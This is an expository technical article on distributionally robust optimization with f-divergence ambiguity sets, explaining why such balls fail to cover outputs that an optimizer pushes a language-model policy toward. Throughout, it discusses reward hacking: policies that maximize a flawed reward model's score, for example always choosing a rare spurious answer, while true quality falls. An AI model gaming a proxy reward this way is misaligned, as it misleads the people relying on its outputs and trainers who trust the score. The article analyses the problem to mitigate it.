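# Support mismatch between f-divergence ambiguity sets and the outputs optimizers find

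## Robust optimization, support, and the outputs an optimizer chooses

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way to make decisions when the distribution behind the data is uncertain. The decision-maker fixes a set of distributions near the data and picks the decision whose worst average loss over that set is smallest. A common choice of set is a ball in an f-divergence, a measure of difference between two distributions that averages a convex function f of the ratio of their probabilities. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Because these measures compare probabilities outcome by outcome, a ball around a finite data set may contain only reweightings of outcomes already in the data. An optimizer that searches for high scores can settle on outcomes that are not in the data. Support mismatch is the gap between the outcomes the ball covers and those the optimizer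 chooses.

### A reward model and a policy optimized against it

Language model training gives a concrete example of the problem. A developer collects answers to prompts, people grade or compare them, and the developer fits a reward model that predicts an answer's grade. The developer then trains a policy, the model that will produce answers, to raise the reward model's score. Mathematically, a policy is a probability distribution over outputs, where an output is one complete answer. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A variant called best-of-N skips the policy training. It draws N answers from the unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest score.

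Reward models have flaws, some of them odd. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers to one prompt, A, B and C. The score mixes true acceptability, with weight 0.6, and a spurious feature that is strongest in C.

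| Answer | Probability under the original generator | True acceptability | Reward model's score | Score minus acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

Score and acceptability are positively correlated under the generator because A beats B on both and C is rare. But a policy that maximizes the score always chooses C. Compared with the generator, it raises the average score from 0.55 to 0.64 and lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.40.

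If the developer grades twenty answers drawn independently from this generator, the chance that none of them is C is 0.98 to the twentieth power, about two in three. Suppose the sample contains ten A's and ten B's.

A generalization guarantee for the reward model bounds its average error on fresh draws from the distribution that supplied the training data. In the example, a fresh draw is the generator's twenty-first answer, which is C one time in fifty, whereas the optimized policy always answers C. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference in prediction quality between the training distribution and the optimized policy's distribution.

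The bound does bear indirectly on the policy. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a reward model's error as the mean squared difference between its score and the true reward, on answers drawn from the original model. To bound the error under another policy, they use a coverage coefficient, which is the average, under the new policy, of the ratio between its probability for an answer and the original model's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy's average absolute error is at most the square root of this coefficient times the original root-mean-square error. For the policy that always answers C, the coefficient is 1/0.02 = 50, so its average absolute error may be about seven times the original root-mean-square error. If the original model gives an answer probability zero, no finite factor bounds the error of a policy that always chooses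 it. The dependence on coverage is unavoidable in general, because Huang and colleagues show that for every algorithm there are problems on which the loss of true reward grows with the square root of the coverage coefficient.

### The min-max problem

If the trouble is that the distribution changes between training and use, a natural repair is to fit a reward model that performs acceptably under a whole range of changes. DRO does this. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Sets defined by moments turned out to be very broad, because strikingly different distributions can share a mean and a variance. In the 2010s researchers began to use neighbourhoods of a reference distribution instead, and the problem then takes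 this form:

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{Q\,:\,D(Q,\hat P)\,\le\,\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\big[\ell(x,Z)\big]$$

Here x is the decision, which for a reward model means its parameters. Z is an outcome, such as an answer with its grade, and ℓ is the loss, such as the error of the prediction. P̂ is the nominal distribution, the centre of the ball. D measures the difference between distributions, and the radius ρ is the largest difference from P̂ allowed. The ambiguity set contains every distribution Q that satisfies this constraint. Robust optimization chooses the reward model whose largest average loss over the distributions in the ambiguity set is smallest. If ρ = 0 and D is zero only when the distributions agree, the set contains only P̂ and the problem reduces to ordinary training.

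How much protection this gives depends on which distributions the set contains, and two definitions make this precise. The support of a distribution consists of the outcomes to which it gives positive probability. For the twenty graded answers, P̂ gives one half to A, one half to B and nothing to C, so its support is {A, B}. A distribution Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P̂, written Q ≪ P̂, if every set of outcomes with probability zero under P̂ also has probability zero under Q. The distribution (0.9, 0.1, 0) over A, B and C meets this condition, but (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) does not, even though its probabilities for A and B are much closer to those of P̂. The relation is not symmetric, since P̂ is absolutely continuous with respect to (0.45, 0.45, 0.10).

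For continuous distributions, the support is the smallest closed set that has probability one, and one distribution's support can lie inside another's without the first distribution being absolutely continuous with respect to the second. For example, a distribution that puts all its probability on the point one half has its support inside the interval from 0 to 1, which is the support of the uniform distribution on that interval. But it is not absolutely continuous with respect to the uniform distribution, which gives every single point probability zero.

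Let the loss be the amount by which the reward model overrates an answer, shown in the last column of the table. The average loss under any Q ≪ P̂ is a weighted average of −0.28 and −0.12, so it cannot exceed −0.12, whatever the radius. A robust analysis confined to such distributions would certify that the reward model underrates answers by at least 0.12 on average. Yet the average loss is 0.24 for a policy that always answers C.

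### The support argument

Stated generally, the objection to f-divergence balls runs as follows.

1. The ball contains only distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to P̂, so it does no more than reweight the outputs that P̂ already contains.
2. A strong optimizer moves the policy's probability to outputs that P̂ lacks.
3. The policy's distribution therefore lies outside the ball at every radius, and the robust guarantee does not cover it.

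Step 1 is a mathematical claim whose truth depends on f. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, list it among the well-known shortcomings of these balls and give KL divergence as a case where it holds. They also give a case where it fails, Burg entropy, which is KL divergence with its arguments reversed. A Burg entropy ball contains distributions that shift some probability to any given set of outcomes, and the amount depends on the radius, not on how extreme the set is. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, many works on DRO add Q ≪ P̂ as a separate constraint, and Step 1 then holds for every f.

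Step 2 is an empirical claim, and the usual evidence supports only a weaker one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on a language model trained on medical questions against a rubric, a list of grading criteria. The model's quality on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the score it was trained to raise kept climbing to 72%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same divergence as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. These results show that score and quality diverge under optimization, but not that the harmful outputs were missing from any particular distribution.

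The failure can occur even when the optimizer stays within the underlying model's support. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes best-of-N exactly for a model with five possible outputs and N up to 4,096. As N grows, the true reward rises from 0.3085 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as selection concentrates on one low-quality output that was initially rare. Best-of-N only returns outputs the model can produce, so it stays within the model's support at every N. But a small graded sample from the same model could easily have missed the rare output. Whether step 2 holds therefore depends on P̂ as much as on the optimizer.

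Step 3 has a gap, because a distribution inside the ball has the guarantee automatically, but one outside it may still have a guarantee for another reason. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) restricts its ambiguity set to reweightings of a sample of n draws and shrinks the radius in proportion to 1/n. If the true distribution is continuous, it lies outside every such ball, since every reweighting puts all its probability on the n sampled points. Under the paper's conditions, the worst-case value is still an upper confidence bound, exact in the limit of large samples, on the lowest loss achievable under the true distribution. The proof works because the sample came from that distribution. In the reward-model case, the graded answers did not come from the optimized policy, so the proof does not apply, and step 3 holds unless another argument provides a guarantee,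 such as an assumption about how reward varies between similar answers.

The support argument has an informal precursor in the literature on Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, and one of them, extremal Goodhart, is close to the support argument. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define it as the case where selecting for a metric pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. They give two causes. In "model insufficiency", the learned relationship was only approximately right, and selection leads to regions where the neglected terms matter. In a "change in regime", the relationship was right for the observed region but is different elsewhere, as when a gauge reads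 too low in winds beyond its design tolerance.

Extremal Goodhart is broader than support mismatch, since a region can be unfamiliar without having probability zero. Garrabrant's taxonomy also includes regressional Goodhart, which no change of support would fix. In this case the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise, even among familiar outcomes.

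### Two uses of a ball

This field uses balls around a distribution in two ways, and excluding an output from the ball has opposite consequences in the two cases. In DRO, the ball is the set of shifts that a decision must survive. An imagined adversary picks Q from the ball, so the decision has no protection against an output that no Q can contain. The ball can also be used to restrict the policy. The optimizer must then stay inside the ball, or be penalized for its distance from the centre, and the policy cannot exploit an output that the ball excludes.

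*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) fits a reward model for the worst case over all distributions within distance ρ of the training distribution, then optimizes a policy with a KL penalty. If the training distribution gives C probability zero, the reward model's error on C never enters the worst case. The policy never produces C if the KL penalty's reference distribution gives it probability zero.

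With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β). Huang and colleagues instead use a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, the f-divergence that averages the squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1. Their policy is also the reference probability times a factor that depends on the score. Under both penalties, an output with zero reference probability therefore keeps zero probability as long as this factor is finite. But this protects only against outputs that the reference excludes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively likely, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty with no more true utility than the base model.

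A set of possible rewards to guard against can also become a restriction on the policy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) let an adversary choose the true reward function from all those that have a given correlation with the proxy under a reference policy. Apart from constants, the resulting worst-case objective is the proxy reward, scaled by the correlation, minus a penalty that grows with the χ²-divergence between the policy and the reference. Where the reference policy has probability zero, the correlation places no constraint on the reward, and the adversary can make it arbitrarily bad. The paper's guarantee of improvement therefore holds only for policies that are absolutely continuous with respect to the reference.

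### Three candidates for the centre

P̂ may be the finite sample of graded outputs, as in Duchi and colleagues, or the distribution that generated the sample. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) centres its ambiguity set on that distribution and uses samples to approximate the resulting loss. P̂ may also be a reference language model, the usual centre when the ball restricts a policy. The generating distribution and the reference model are the same if the developer graded only answers drawn from the reference model, but not if the answers came from people or from several other models.

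Whether a KL ball can include the policy that always answers C depends on the distribution at its center. The policy's KL divergence from the twenty graded answers is infinite, so no radius is large enough to include it. Its KL divergence from the generator is the logarithm of 50, about 3.9, so a ball of that radius around the generator contains it. If a language model gives every text some positive probability, a large enough ball around it can likewise include a policy that always gives the same answer, but the radius needed grows without limit as the model's probability for that answer shrinks.

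## A KL ball around a finite set of graded answers

Suppose a developer has N different graded answers and uses a nominal distribution P̂ that gives each one probability 1/N. No distribution Q in a KL ball around P̂ gives any probability to an ungraded answer, however large the ball's finite radius, because KL(Q‖P̂) is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to an answer that has zero probability under P̂.

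### The formula and the price of an unseen answer

An f-divergence starts from a convex function f, defined for t ≥ 0, with f(1) = 0. When the outcomes form a list, the divergence of Q from P̂ is

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_i \hat p_i\, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{\hat p_i}\right)$$

where qᵢ and p̂ᵢ are the probabilities of outcome i under Q and P̂. If p̂ᵢ = 0, the ratio has no value. By convention the term then equals qᵢ·f∞, where f∞, the slope at infinity, is the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. If qᵢ is zero as well, the term is zero. The convention comes from a limit: if P̂ gave the outcome a tiny probability ε, its term would be

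$$\varepsilon\, f\!\left(\frac{q}{\varepsilon}\right)= q\cdot\frac{f(q/\varepsilon)}{q/\varepsilon}\ \longrightarrow\ q\, f_\infty \quad\text{as } \varepsilon\to 0.$$

So f∞ is the amount added to the divergence per unit of probability placed where P̂ has none. For KL divergence, f(t) = t log t and f(t)/t = log t. For the Pearson χ²-divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)² and f(t)/t = t − 2 + 1/t. Both ratios grow without limit as t increases, so f∞ is infinite for both divergences. Names vary between authors. Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, call the Pearson version the "modified χ²-distance" and use "χ²-distance" for the version with the arguments reversed, whose f∞ is finite.

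If f∞ is infinite, a finite divergence requires Q ≪ P̂. The proof takes three steps.

1. Adding a multiple of (t − 1) to f changes no divergence, because both distributions sum to one. With a suitable multiple, f is nonnegative everywhere, and so is every term of the sum.
2. If Q gives probability q > 0 to an answer with p̂ = 0, that answer's term is q·f∞, which is infinite. No other term is negative, so nothing can offset it.
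3. The divergence is therefore infinite, and Q lies outside the ball at every finite radius.

Kuhn and colleagues state the same result for continuous distributions, with densities in place of probabilities. A policy has infinite divergence from the sample if it ever gives an ungraded answer, whether it does so one time in a billion or every time. When f∞ is finite, the second step fails, and a ball can include policies that give ungraded answers.

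### Five graded answers and a sixth

Suppose five graded answers each have probability 0.2 under P̂. A fixed reward model has losses of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 on them, which average 0.08. A sixth possible answer, which nobody graded, has loss 1.

To find the worst case in a KL ball of radius ρ, an imagined adversary chooses probabilities qᵢ that maximize the average loss Σqᵢℓᵢ. The probabilities must sum to one, and their KL divergence from P̂ must not exceed ρ. By the proof above, the adversary cannot give the sixth answer any probability. With a multiplier λ for the KL constraint and μ for the sum, setting the derivative with respect to qᵢ to zero gives

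$$\ell_i-\lambda\left(\log\frac{q_i}{\hat p_i}+1\right)-\mu=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_i=\frac{\hat p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j \hat p_j\,e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}.$$

The adversary multiplies each answer's probability by exp(loss/λ) and rescales. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with loss in place of score and λ in place of β. λ falls as the radius grows. A large λ leaves the weights almost equal, and a λ near zero puts nearly all the weight on the answer with the highest loss.

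In the example, let a = exp(0.1/λ). The five weights are in the proportions 1, 1, a, a and a², and the worst-case loss is 0.2a(1 + a)/(2 + 2a + a²). Choosing a so that the KL divergence equals ρ gives the middle columns below. The last column gives the corresponding worst case for a Pearson χ² ball.

| Radius ρ | KL ball: weight on the fifth answer | KL ball: worst-case loss | χ² ball: worst-case loss |
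|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 0.366 | 0.114 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0.623 | 0.155 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0.835 | 0.182 | 0.154 |
| 1.5 | 0.981 | 0.198 | 0.167 |
| log 5 ≈ 1.61 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

For small changes in the weights, the χ²-divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so the same radius gives a different degree of caution under each.

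Both worst cases level off at 0.2, the highest loss in the sample. For N equally weighted answers, the KL divergence of Q from P̂ equals log N minus the entropy of Q, so its maximum is log N, reached when Q puts all its mass on one answer. The χ²-divergence equals N·Σqᵢ² − 1, and its maximum, N − 1, occurs at the same distributions. Once ρ reaches log 5 for KL, or 4 for χ², the ball contains every distribution on the five answers, so a larger radius adds nothing. With a million graded answers, the KL ball reaches this limit at a radius of about 13.8.

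The χ² adversary removes the two zero-loss answers at ρ = 0.875, before it reaches this limit. The KL adversary keeps all five answers until ρ = log 5, then drops four at once. Love and Bayraksan found the same pattern in a small electricity-planning problem with six scenarios. At a KL radius of 0.92, the worst-case distribution gave 72% of the probability to the most expensive scenario and a little to each of the others. At the matching χ² radius of 1.845, it gave three scenarios zero probability.

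A policy that always gives the sixth answer has an average loss of 1, five times the largest average loss possible in either ball. The average loss still exceeds 0.2 if a policy gives the sixth answer only a little more than 13% of the time and otherwise draws evenly from the five graded answers.

The worst-case loss can also be written without an adversary. Love and Bayraksan give a general dual formula for these problems, which for KL simplifies to

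$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\sum_i \hat p_i\, e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big\}.$$

The sixth answer's loss appears in this formula only in a term multiplied by p̂ = 0, so raising that loss from 1 to 1,000 would not change the robust loss.

### Continuous distributions and perfect fits

A KL or Pearson χ² ball around a finite sample excludes every continuous distribution, even one that produced the data. Texts are discrete, but a sample can still miss most possible texts. Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, describe this problem for power, gas and transport networks. A network with n parts that can fail has 2ⁿ possible failure states, and historical records contain few of them because failures are rare. They reject f-divergence balls partly because these give probability only to failure states already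 on record. This criticism is too broad when applied to all f-divergences, because the restriction holds only if f∞ is infinite or the ball's definition separately requires Q ≪ P̂.

If a reward model has zero loss on every graded answer, its robust loss is zero at every radius, because every distribution in the ball averages only zeros. Near-perfect fits behave similarly. If losses are nonnegative and average ε over N equally weighted answers, no single loss exceeds Nε, so neither does the robust loss. Two reward models can fit all the grades perfectly and still disagree completely about the ungraded sixth answer. Their robust losses are both zero, so the robust objective gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

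### Reweighting and trained networks

This limitation matters in practice because large neural networks can often fit their training data perfectly. Hu, Niu and colleagues had earlier found a related difficulty with classifiers in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018). They studied training that minimizes an adversarially reweighted loss over an f-divergence ball. The method targets shifted distributions, but they proved that it ends up with a classifier that exactly fits the training distribution. They traced this to the losses used in classification and to the very wide variety of distributions in the ball.

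When the loss counts each example as either right or wrong, the adversary moves probability towards the misclassified examples, and how much it can move depends only on their total share. With a KL radius of 0.1, an ordinary error rate of 20% becomes a robust error rate of about 40%, and 40% becomes about 62%. A lower ordinary error rate never gives a higher robust one, so a classifier that minimizes the ordinary rate also minimizes the robust rate. Hu and colleagues proposed a modified method and reported that it overcame this problem in experiments.

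*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (2020) examined a version of DRO that minimizes the worst average loss over predefined groups. It found that this version fails when applied naively to overparameterized networks, which have more parameters than training examples. If such a network's average training loss vanishes, its worst-group training loss does too. Its failures on some groups come from poor generalization to new examples, which the training loss doesn't measure.

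This leaves open whether reweighting can still steer training towards a better model among the many that fit the data. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) examines that question. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the unweighted average loss. The paper considers any procedure that assigns weights to the training examples, possibly new ones at each step, and takes a step to reduce the weighted loss. DRO around a sample belongs to this class because every Q ≪ P̂ is a set of weights on the sample.

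The simplest result concerns a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained by gradient descent on squared error. Each step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total change stays in the space spanned by those inputs, whatever the weights. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point reachable from a given start fits every example. Any reweighting procedure that drives the training error to zero therefore ends at the same point as ordinary training from that start.

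Zhai and colleagues illustrated the result with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, training with fixed weights that balance the two digits, and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

They also proved that the training error reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and every example's weight settles at a positive value. DRO does not guarantee the second condition. In the five-answer example, a χ² adversary with a radius of 1 gives two of the answers no weight. The result about the final parameters holds without this condition, as long as the training error reaches zero.

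For wide neural networks, Zhai and colleagues proved an approximate version under similar conditions. At any test input of bounded size, the difference between the reweighted network's output and the ordinary network's shrinks towards zero as the width grows. A small penalty on changes to the parameters does not help. If the penalized network still reaches a training error below ε, its outputs differ from the ordinary network's by an amount of order √ε. In the digit experiment, a penalty of strength 0.1 again led all three methods to the same parameters. With a penalty of 10, the methods reached different parameters, but none fitted the training data perfectly.

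Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems cover only linear models and very wide, fully connected networks, and assume that training continues for a long time. Some researchers argue that such wide networks behave differently from those used in practice. Stopping early can also let reweighting do better than ordinary training on some easy tasks, though Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which it gave no significant improvement in real applications. By contrast, a perfect fit has zero robust loss regardless of the network or training procedure.

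Zhai and colleagues point to a 2022 result showing that, for linear classifiers, changing the loss function lets the weights affect the final model. Once an example is safely on the correct side of the boundary, the new loss falls polynomially rather than exponentially, as the usual logistic loss does. They also recommend collecting or generating more training data and starting from a better pretrained model. Extra data addresses support mismatch more directly, because grading the sixth answer adds its loss of 1 to the robust objective, which no choice of weights on the first five can do.

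### The ball as a confidence region

The main defence of these balls is that their designers had a different problem in mind. A sample gives only approximate frequencies, and an optimizer that compares many decisions on the same sample will tend to pick one that benefits from its accidents. Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues, who introduced the approach in 2013, chose the radius so that the ball would be a confidence region for the distribution behind the sample. Love and Bayraksan give their formula as

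$$\rho_N=\frac{f''(1)}{2N}\,\chi^2_{\,n-1,\,1-\alpha}$$

Here n is the number of possible outcomes, N is the number of observations, and f″(1) is the second derivative of f at 1, which is 1 for KL and 2 for Pearson χ². The last factor is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

The formula works because every smooth f looks like a parabola near t = 1. When the sample frequencies are close to the true probabilities, the divergence between them is therefore approximately a multiple of Pearson's goodness-of-fit statistic divided by N, which is where the 1/N in the radius comes from. For large samples that statistic follows a chi-squared distribution, so we can calculate how large a divergence chance alone is likely to produce.

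For five possible answers and 95% confidence, the chi-squared value is 9.49, which gives a KL radius of 0.047 for 100 observations and 0.0047 for 1,000. If each answer makes up a fifth of the sample, with the losses used above, the robust loss is 0.103 for 100 observations and 0.087 for 1,000. The excess over the sample average of 0.08 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

When N is large, about 95% of samples produce a ball that contains the true distribution. Whenever the ball contains it, the robust loss is at least as large as the true expected loss for every decision at once, including one that the optimizer chose after seeing the data. This protects against overfitting. In the reward-model setting, the guarantee covers the search over the reward model's parameters, as long as the answers keep coming from the distribution that supplied the sample. It does not cover a policy's later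 search for high-scoring answers, because that search changes the distribution.

The condition that N is large also matters. A sample of twenty answers from the earlier generator misses answer C about two times in three, and the KL ball around any such sample excludes the generator. A nominal 95% confidence region built from twenty answers therefore contains the generator at most one time in three. The developer needs about 150 answers for a 95% chance of seeing C at least once.

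The bound that Duchi and colleagues prove does not need the ball to contain the true distribution. This allows a smaller radius, based on a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom regardless of how many outcomes are possible. With f scaled so that f″(1) = 2 and a radius of ρ/N, their robust loss is approximately

$$\text{average loss in the sample}+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{N}\times\text{variance of the loss}}.$$

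With 1,000 observations in the five-answer example, a one-sided 95% bound uses ρ = 2.71 and adds 0.004 to the sample average, compared with 0.007 under Ben-Tal's calibration. In the formula, the robust term depends on how much the loss varies among the answers. If a reward model fits every graded answer perfectly, the sample variance is zero and the term disappears.

Under either calibration, the ball is far too small to contain a strongly optimized policy, even one that gives only graded answers. A policy that always gives the fifth answer has a KL divergence of 1.61 from the sample, about 340 times Ben-Tal's radius for 1,000 observations. A ball that shrinks as 1/N therefore excludes such policies for a reason unrelated to support.

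### Shifts in the mix of known cases

A developer who expects the distribution to change can keep the radius fixed as the sample grows. Suppose that 90% of the questions used to train a reward model concern cooking and 10% concern medicine, while after deployment the shares are equal. If the answers within each subject stay the same, the KL divergence of the new mix from the old one is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51,$$

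so a ball of radius 0.51 around the original distribution contains the new one. Zhai and colleagues call a change of this kind a subpopulation shift and distinguish it from a test distribution with new environments that the training data lacked. An f-divergence ball suits the first situation, because a change in the mix is a reweighting. The same ball also contains many less plausible reweightings, such as one that concentrates on a few difficult answers within each subject. This is the breadth that Hu and colleagues criticized.

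Some evidence suggests that the approach works for such shifts. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) reports that DRO often improved performance on real tasks, including generalization to unknown subpopulations and accuracy on the hardest cases. It also shows that robustness sometimes makes a model learn more slowly from data. The results of Zhai and colleagues do not contradict these gains, because they concern models that fit their training data almost perfectly. A smaller or strongly regularized model still has training errors, and reweighting can change which of them it reduces.

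Love and Bayraksan recommend limiting the ball to observed cases when scenarios come strictly from observation and the modeller has little theoretical understanding of the problem. They suggest considering a divergence that can give unobserved scenarios positive probability if experts can name important ones that are missing from the data.

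## Divergences that admit unseen outputs

Total variation, Hellinger distance and reverse KL have a finite f∞, unlike KL and Pearson χ². A ball of any positive radius in one of the first three contains distributions that give some probability to outputs nobody graded. Step 1 of the support argument is therefore false for such a ball, unless the ball's definition separately requires Q ≪ P̂.

### What f(0) and f∞ determine

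The penalty for adding an unseen outcome depends on f∞, and the penalty for dropping an observed one depends on f(0). If Q gives zero probability to an outcome that has probability p̂ in the sample, that outcome adds p̂·f(0) to the divergence. The table lists f∞ and f(0) for six common divergences.

| Divergence | f(t) | f(0) | f∞ | f(0) + f∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
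| Reverse KL | −log t + t − 1 | ∞ | 1 | ∞ |
| Total variation | ½ max(t − 1, 1 − t) | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pearson χ² | (t − 1)² | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Neyman χ² | (t − 1)²/t | ∞ | 1 | ∞ |

Each f in the table has a minimum of zero at t = 1. Adding c(t − 1) to f, for any constant c, would lower f(0) by c and raise f∞ by c, so their sum would not change.

Reverse KL is also called Burg entropy or likelihood divergence. Neyman χ² is Pearson χ² with its arguments swapped, and swapping the arguments of any f-divergence swaps f(0) and f∞. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P̂ assign to any one event. Total variation and Hellinger are symmetric, so f(0) equals f∞ for each. Some definitions of total variation omit the factor ½, which doubles its entries and the radius of any given ball.

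Love and Bayraksan classify divergences by these two limits. A divergence can "suppress" a scenario if f(0) is finite, because the ball may then contain distributions that give an observed outcome zero probability. It can "pop" a scenario if f∞ is finite, because the ball then contains distributions that give an unobserved outcome positive probability. KL and Pearson χ² can only suppress, reverse KL and Neyman χ² can only pop, and total variation and Hellinger can do both. The J-divergence, the sum of KL and reverse KL, can do neither.

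Their advice on suppression depends on the quality of the data. If the scenarios come from good observations, a modeller may prefer a divergence that keeps all of them. If the data are poorly sampled or come from opinion, letting the adversary drop some scenarios may give a more robust solution.

### How much probability an unseen outcome can receive

Suppose Q places probability ε on outcomes that P̂ lacks and scales every observed outcome down by the factor 1 − ε. Every observed outcome then has the ratio 1 − ε, and the unseen ones add ε·f∞, so

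$$D_f(Q\,\|\,\hat P)=f(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon f_\infty.$$

Because f is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that scaling the probabilities of all observed outcomes by the same factor gives the smallest divergence for a given unseen probability ε. Setting this divergence equal to ρ therefore gives the largest unseen probability in a ball of radius ρ.

Moving a fraction ε of each seen output's probability to unseen outputs gives a total variation of ε/2 + ε/2, so a radius of ρ allows ε = ρ. The reverse KL divergence is −log(1 − ε) − ε + ε = −log(1 − ε), so ε = 1 − e^(−ρ). The same calculation gives ε = ρ − ρ²/4 for Hellinger, up to the divergence's maximum of ρ = 2, and ε = ρ/(1 + ρ) for Neyman χ².

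| Radius ρ | Total variation | Hellinger | Reverse KL | Neyman χ² | KL or Pearson χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.393 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.865 | 0.667 | 0 |

As Kuhn and colleagues explain, a reverse KL ball around a discrete sample contains exactly the distributions under which the observed data reach a certain likelihood. With N observations and radius ρ, the data must be at least e^(−Nρ) times as likely under Q as under P̂. If Q rules out an observed outcome, the likelihood is zero, so f(0) must be infinite. Including an unseen outcome only makes the data somewhat less likely. If Q gives that outcome probability ε and scales down the probabilities in P̂ evenly, the likelihood is multiplied by (1 − ε)^N, the chance of missing the outcome N times in a row.

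As a confidence region, the reverse KL ball can contain the generator behind the sample of ten A's and ten B's, which the KL ball could not. The generator's reverse KL divergence from that sample is −log 0.98, or about 0.02. Ben-Tal's formula for the radius, applied to three outcomes and twenty observations, gives 0.15 at 95% confidence, so the ball contains the generator. C can have a probability of up to 0.139 within the ball, and an outcome with that probability would be missing from twenty draws 5% of the time.

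Kuhn and colleagues also report optimality results for these sets. With a radius that shrinks as 1/N, the worst-case loss is asymptotically the least conservative upper confidence bound on the expected loss at a fixed confidence level. With a constant radius r, it is the least conservative bound whose chance of failure falls as e^(−rN). Both results concern the distribution that produced the sample, so neither covers a policy that an optimizer later shifts away from that distribution.

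### A policy whose outputs are all unseen

Part of the support argument holds for every f-divergence. If a policy gives only unseen outputs, every observed outcome has a ratio of zero. The observed outcomes then contribute f(0) in total and the unseen outputs contribute f∞, so the policy's divergence from the sample is f(0) + f∞.

No distribution can be further from P̂ than the policy. Because f is convex, f(t) ≤ f(0) + t·f∞. Averaging this bound over P̂ and adding the divergence's term for unseen outcomes gives at most f(0) + f∞ for any Q. If this maximum is finite, any ball that contains the policy also contains every other distribution. The radius required is 1 for total variation and 2 for Hellinger. If the maximum is infinite, no ball of finite radius contains the policy.

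Reverse KL belongs to the second group even though its balls admit unseen outputs. A policy that gives unseen outputs 99% of the time and otherwise follows the sample lies in a reverse KL ball of radius 4.6. The radius must be 6.9 if the policy gives unseen outputs 99.9% of the time, and no finite radius is large enough if it always gives them.

The policy that always answers C is therefore outside every informative ball around the twenty graded answers, whichever f the developer chose. A ball of maximum radius includes it, but the robust loss is then the highest loss of any possible outcome, whatever the data.

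### Why the worst unseen outcome takes all the new probability

In this formula, the divergence depends only on ε, the total probability given to unseen outcomes. It is the same whether that probability goes to one outcome or a thousand, and whether or not those outcomes resemble anything in the sample. An adversary who wants to raise the average loss therefore puts all the unseen probability on the unseen outcome with the highest loss, because moving some to an outcome with lower loss would leave the divergence unchanged and raise the average loss less.

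Love and Bayraksan prove that the unseen outcome must also have a loss at least as high as that of every observed outcome. Adding probability to an observed outcome increases the divergence at rate f′(t), which for a convex f never exceeds f∞, the rate for an unseen outcome. If an observed outcome has a higher loss than the unseen one, the adversary can therefore raise the expected loss more, with no greater increase in divergence, by adding the probability to the observed outcome instead.

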